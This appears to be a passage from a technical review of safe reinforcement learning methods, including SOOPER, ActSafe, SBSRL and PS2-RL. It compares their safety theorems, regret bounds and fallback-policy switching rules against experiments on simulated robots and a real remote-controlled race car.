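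Before each action, the agent estimates the total cost of taking that action and then leaving the rest of the episode to the fallback policy. A strict estimate would use the plausible dynamics with the highest cost, but finding them is intractable. SOOPER instead uses the predicted dynamics and adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

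The first action is $a$, and the fallback policy picks all later ones. If $\lambda$ is large enough, $Q_n$ is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible dynamics. The agent also keeps a running tally $C_t$ of the discounted cost so far in the episode. It takes its proposed action only if

$$C_t + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d$$

Otherwise the fallback policy takes over and stays in control until the episode ends.

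Suppose the limit is 15, the tally is 6, and discounting is negligible. The agent proposes a shortcut between two obstacles. The model predicts that taking the shortcut and then driving with the fallback policy will add a cost of 5, and the uncertainty penalties add another 5. The total is 16, so the fallback policy takes over. Some episodes later, the model is more accurate and the penalties add only 2. The total is now 13, so the agent may take the shortcut.

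The safety proof goes through the episode step by step. It assumes that the fallback policy meets the limit from the start of the episode. The agent takes an action of its own only if the test shows that this action, followed by the fallback policy, keeps the expected total below the limit. If the next action fails the test, the agent switches to the fallback policy, which is the case the previous test checked. Engineers therefore need to know only that the fallback policy is safe from the usual starting states, not from every state the agent might reach.

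### Practice episodes that end at the handover

The agent improves its own policy mostly in episodes simulated with the learned model. A simulated episode ends when the fallback policy would take over in reality. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a deliberately low estimate of the reward the fallback policy would have collected from there.

Suppose the fallback policy would earn a reward of 40 by driving around the obstacles, while a careful route that passes the test would earn 70. An agent that triggers the handover gets only 40, so it learns to take the careful route. If every such route earned less than 40, triggering the handover would be better. The agent needs no separate safety penalty, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads it to collect data that will later allow the test to be relaxed.

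Wendl and colleagues tested these early endings on a cart that has to swing up a pole and on a simulated race car. The agent triggered the fallback policy less and less often as it trained with early endings, but its costs stayed high without them because its training data had no information about which actions triggered a handover.

### What the guarantee requires and what it leaves out

The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode's expected discounted cost stays within the limit. It has these conditions:

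- Engineers know Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the reward and the cost.
- They know an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, a number that nobody can yet derive reliably from engineering knowledge.
- The random disturbances are Gaussian and independent from step to step.
- The model is calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics lie within its intervals for every state and action, in every episode.
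- The fallback policy meets the cost limit under all dynamics that are plausible before learning starts.

The last condition is hard to meet. If a simulator differs from the real car, someone has to specify a range for the difference, and the fallback policy has to be safe across that whole range. A range that is too narrow may leave out the real car, but widening it too far may mean that no policy is safe across all of it.

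Like any limit on expected cost, the guarantee does not ensure safety in every state. With a limit of 15, the agent may take an action with a 1 percent chance of a crash with a cost of 1,000, as long as its other expected costs stay below 5. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states and learning without resets between episodes to future work.

### The regret bound at a million episodes

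A second theorem concerns the speed of learning. It bounds the regret $R(N)$, the total reward that the agent loses over $N$ episodes compared with the best safe policy:

$$R(N) \leq O\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}\right)$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the information gain. If it grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

Take a squared-exponential kernel with three inputs, such as a pendulum's angle, its speed and the motor command. The information gain then grows as the fourth power of a logarithm. For a million episodes, with all constants set to 1,

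$$N\ln N \approx 1.4\times 10^{7}, \qquad \ln(N \ln N) \approx 16.44, \qquad 16.44^4 \approx 73{,}000, \qquad 73{,}000^{7/2} \approx 10^{17}$$

Multiplying by $\sqrt N = 1{,}000$ gives a bound of about $10^{20}$. If the reward per step is at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can collect more than 100 in discounted reward per episode, so the total loss over a million episodes is at most $10^8$. The bound is a trillion times larger than that. It first drops below the maximum possible loss for the same number of episodes at about $10^{55}$ episodes.

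The constants make this worse. The proof has to relate actions that the best policy would take to actions that the fallback policy takes, and it does this with a ratio of their probabilities. The ratio contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{D^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two actions and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the fallback policy's random variation. With two controls that each range from −1 to 1, $D^2$ is 8. If $\sigma_a$ is 0.2, the factor is $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, and the regret bound contains its square.

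With a rougher kernel, the bound may not guarantee convergence. For the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$ that Turchetta and colleagues used in their Mars experiment, the known growth of the information gain makes the bound grow faster than $N$ even with a single input.

This does not affect the safety theorem, which holds however slowly the agent learns. But the regret bound cannot explain why SOOPER learned its tasks in a practical number of episodes.

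### What the program runs instead

In the program, an ensemble of neural networks replaces the Gaussian process. Each network learns to predict the next state, and the standard deviation of their predictions serves as $\sigma_n$. The predictions are usually close together where the networks have training data and further apart elsewhere, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose five networks predict speeds of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 for a car on a patch of ice that is missing from their data. The standard deviation is about 0.006, so the penalty for uncertainty is close to zero. If the true speed is 0.9, the prediction is wrong by more than 60 standard deviations, and the agent needs a much larger penalty.

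Wendl and colleagues report that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were reliable in practice, and they mention methods that recalibrate a model after training. These methods adjust the width of the intervals by comparing them with observed outcomes, which can help in situations like those already recorded. But the theorem assumes that the intervals hold everywhere, including in states that nobody has visited because they may be dangerous.

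The penalty weight $\lambda$ also differs between theorem and program. The theorem sets it to

$$\lambda = \bar C\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta_N}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar C$ is at least the highest cost of a single step, $d_S$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, seven state variables, a multiplier of 2 and a noise of 0.1, $\lambda$ is about 7,200. If the model's uncertainty is only 0.001 at every step, the penalties add up to about 720 over an episode, although the true discounted cost can never exceed 100. With these numbers the agent would fail its own test at every step, and the fallback policy would do all the driving. In the program, $\lambda$ is a setting that the user tunes.

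The experiments also measure a slightly different quantity from the one the theorem limits, because Wendl and colleagues estimate costs without discounting, usually as an average over 128 episodes. "No violation" in simulation means that this average stayed below the limit, though single episodes may have exceeded it.

### Simulated robots and a real race car

In the main simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback policies under altered physics and then let SOOPER learn under the true physics. In most tasks, they changed quantities such as pole length, friction and motor gearing. For the race car, the training simulator left out the interaction between tyres and ground.

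SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning in all five tasks, including one with a walking humanoid. The tasks came from two standard benchmarks and a racing simulator, and each result comes from five random seeds. Competing methods started from the same cautious policies, but some exceeded the limits.

SOOPER also learned to swing up the pole from images, using three greyscale frames of 64 by 64 pixels. An encoder network, trained beforehand under the altered physics, turned each image into a shorter list of numbers, and SOOPER learned its dynamics model on those lists. It met the limit and came close to the best possible performance. Because the encoder came from a closely related task, this result doesn't solve the general problem of finding a distance between images that reflects danger.

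In another test, the fallback policy was learned from two million recorded steps of a Safety Gym task. SOOPER again stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the competing methods.

The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled car. The car received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback policy came from a physics simulator. Across five seeds, the car stayed within its cost limit throughout learning and ended with about twice the fallback policy's reward. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fallback policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, roughly ten minutes of real driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the limit.

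The car could still touch the tyres, because the constraint only limits the kinetic energy lost in collisions. Vignola and colleagues, who used the same setup, chose a limit of 15 to allow light contact. A toy car can withstand this, but a full-sized car near pedestrians would need a much stricter limit, which would leave the agent less room to depart from its fallback policy.

### Safe sets of policies and samples of models

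SOOPER grew out of *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), a paper by some of the same researchers. *ActSafe* applies SafeOpt's idea to whole policies. The agent starts with a set of policies known to be safe. A new policy joins the set if the worst-case cost of some policy already in it, plus a bound on how much the two policies' costs can differ, stays within the limit. The agent first runs the policies in this set that lead it through the most uncertain states, then pursues reward in a second phase.

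The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. It also bounds the length of the first phase, but the bound grows with the sixth power of the episode length $T$, a factor of $10^{12}$ when $T = 100$.

The algorithm in the theorem is hard to implement for continuous states and actions, as its developers, As and colleagues, acknowledge. Their practical version drops the explicit set and checks each policy using a pessimistic estimate of its cost. With Gaussian processes, it incurred no costs on a pendulum and a cart-pole in ten episodes of exploration. A version that used the average prediction and ignored the uncertainty did incur costs.

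As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks for Safety Gym tasks with camera images. They consider it impractical to keep an agent safe with an untrained network and no other knowledge, so the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. This warm-up was as long as 200 standard Safety Gym episodes but made up less than 5 percent of all the data. Afterwards, the agent still broke its constraints, but much less than earlier methods did. The warm-up may be acceptable if a lab can supervise it, but it leaves the agent without protection during the part of learning in which neural-network agents usually do the most damage.

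Vignola and colleagues look for a different substitute for the worst plausible model. Their algorithm, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), draws $M$ complete models of the dynamics at random from a Gaussian process. It accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost stays below a slightly lowered limit in every one of them. If at least one drawn model is close to the real system, the policy is safe there as well. This happens with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

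$$M \geq \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\left(1-e^{-d_x\left(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta)\right)}\right)}$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $B$ is the norm bound, and $\phi(\zeta)$ is a positive number that grows as the permitted distance $\zeta$ between model and reality shrinks. Even if $\phi$ were zero, $B = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$ would require about 24,000 models for two state variables and $1.4\times 10^{14}$ for seven. The number of models grows exponentially with the number of state variables because a drawn model has to be accurate for all of them at once.

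In fact $\phi$ is well above zero, because $\zeta$ has to be tiny. The algorithm lowers the cost limit by

$$\zeta\,\sqrt{d_x}\;\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. With episodes of 100 steps, two state variables, a highest cost of 1 and a noise of 0.1, lowering the limit by just 1 requires a $\zeta$ of about 0.000007.

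Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their Gaussian-process experiments and five networks in the neural version. They describe the required number of models as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer were enough in practice. They also say that the neural version is a heuristic and that the theorems do not apply to it.

The neural version also drove the race car. The car has seven state variables, but the agent received 45 numbers at each step because it needed recent measurements and commands to compensate for delays. It started with data from 25,000 real steps driven by a safe but mediocre policy. Over 75 episodes with three seeds, the average cost stayed within the limit and the reward rose above that of the initial policy.

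### Exact dynamics, or fewer things to learn

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee, which covers every state the system passes through, but it assumes that the engineer knows the dynamics exactly and that nothing random happens. The neural networks have to learn good behaviour, but not how the system works.

PS2-RL starts from a small base set around a resting point, where a simple linear controller provably keeps the system. A neural network learns a backup policy that brings the system into this set as quickly as possible without passing through unsafe states. The network does not need advance verification because the program simulates the backup policy from the current state at every step. If the simulated path stays safe and reaches the base set within a fixed time, the current state is safe. A final layer of the main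 policy network replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that keeps such a path available.

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and the backup policy brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car stops after 2 seconds and 10 metres, so a state 12 metres from the wall is safe under a time limit of 2 seconds. A gentler backup policy that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared would need 4 seconds and 20 metres, so the method would forbid this state. Yun and colleagues train the backup policy first because a better one lets the main policy visit more states. An error in the assumed dynamics can break the guarantee. If the real car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop and hits the wall.

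The method needs no grid over the state space. Yun and colleagues tested it on a lane-keeping vehicle and on a quadrotor that flies loops and has ten state variables, which is many for a method that protects every state. They report 100 percent safety and better performance than every method they compared it with. The program checks the simulated path only at a finite number of moments, so the proof also needs a fast enough control rate and some regularity of the dynamics between those moments.

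Gaussian processes can also still be used if they have little to learn. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) first train a policy on recorded data. One of the policy's inputs is a target return, the total it should aim for. During operation, the policy stays fixed and Gaussian processes cautiously tune only the target returns. Wachi and colleagues prove that this tuning is safe with high probability and finds nearly optimal targets.

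The search has few dimensions, as with the robot arm of Baumann and colleagues, but the agent probably can't do much that wasn't already in its recorded data.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, still model the dynamics with Gaussian processes and combine them with a recovery policy. This stays closer to the theory than an ensemble does, but standard Gaussian processes take so much computing time that Vignola and colleagues switched to neural networks.

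The table compares the four methods that learn or run a full control policy on the larger systems described above.

| Method | Prior knowledge in the theorem | What the theorem limits | Largest systems tested | Violations observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER (*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*) | Lipschitz constants, norm bound, fallback policy safe under all plausible dynamics | Expected cost of each episode | Simulated humanoid, cart-pole from images, real race car | None in the average cost |
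| ActSafe (As and colleagues) | Lipschitz constants, norm bound, set of safe policies | Expected cost of each episode | Safety Gym robot with camera images | None with Gaussian processes; some with images, even after the warm-up |
| SBSRL (Vignola and colleagues) | Prior model with a norm bound on its error, a policy that is safe with a margin | Expected cost of each episode | Real race car with 45 inputs | None in the average cost with neural networks |
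| PS2-RL (Yun and colleagues) | Exact dynamics without randomness, certified base set | Safety of every state | Quadrotor with ten state variables | None |

### Whether the proofs explain the good results

PS2-RL runs nearly the algorithm that its theorem describes, so its proof is a good explanation of its safety record. The explanation is less obvious for the other three methods in the table, because their neural versions met the safety limits, or came close, without satisfying the theorems' conditions. The proofs may correctly identify what keeps an agent safe, with numbers that are too conservative. Alternatively, the safety may come from the fallback policy and the simulator or data behind it, and have little to do with the theorems.

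A perfect safety record is not enough to choose between them, because an agent that left every episode to a safe fallback policy would have the same record. SOOPER's car result is more informative because the car stayed safe while earning twice the fallback policy's reward, so it must have departed from that policy a great deal.

Several experiments support the first reading. On the real car, Vignola and colleagues found that SBSRL incurred lower costs during training than a version that started from the same data but used only the average cost estimate of its networks. Experiments by As and colleagues gave the same result on the pendulum and the cart-pole. In SOOPER's cart-pole task, a larger uncertainty penalty made the agent meet the limit more reliably. The prior knowledge was the same in each comparison, so it cannot explain the difference. The caution about uncertainty that all three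 proofs prescribe therefore seems to matter.

SOOPER's switching rule also helps without the rest of SOOPER. Wendl and colleagues added it to CRPO, a standard algorithm for constrained MDPs that has no safety guarantee during learning. With the rule, CRPO learned safely, though more slowly and with less reward than SOOPER.

Wendl and colleagues also tested a simpler fallback policy on a Safety Gym task in which the goal had shrunk to half its size. When they replaced the trained fallback policy with a hand-written one that brakes, the agent still met its limit but learned more slowly. Agents that had to learn a policy from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes. Safety therefore did not require a sophisticated fallback policy, but much of the fast learning came from the policy that the agent started with.

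In another test, Wendl and colleagues disturbed every action with random noise of up to 0.25, where actions range from −1 to 1. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise that is simply added to the next state. The noise in this test met neither condition, and the fallback policies had not been trained with it, but SOOPER remained safe. Wendl and colleagues attribute this to sufficiently conservative fallback policies, which is a more natural explanation than the theorem's formula for $\lambda$.

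Vignola and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against relying on the details of the proofs. They compared three ways of drawing models from a Gaussian process, each with 30 samples. The first follows the construction in the theorem. The second draws new models after every episode, which an extension of the theory covers if the number of samples is large enough. The third draws a new random outcome at every step and falls outside the theory. The first and third had no violations, and the second had very small ones on the cart-pole. All three earned similar rewards. Vignola and colleagues used the third in their main experiments because it is fast and allows a fair comparison with ActSafe.

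The evidence partly supports both readings. The proofs supplied a sound design, in which the agent distrusts its model where data are scarce and always keeps a safe continuation available. The programs could not have been run with the numbers in the theorems, so they used tuned ones instead. The tuned numbers were probably sufficient because of the prior knowledge. An agent that starts with a conservative policy and gradually departs from it needs good uncertainty estimates mostly near its existing data, where neural ensembles are most reliable.

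If this is right, the methods should be weakest against a hazard that is missing from both the simulator and the recorded data, such as a patch of oil on the race track. The networks might then agree on a wrong prediction, and the fallback policy might also be unsafe on the oil. Changing the pole length or friction tests this mildly, as does moving from a simulated car to a real one. A more direct test would place a hazard on the track that is new to both the fallback policy and the model, and count the collisions before the agent learns to avoid it.
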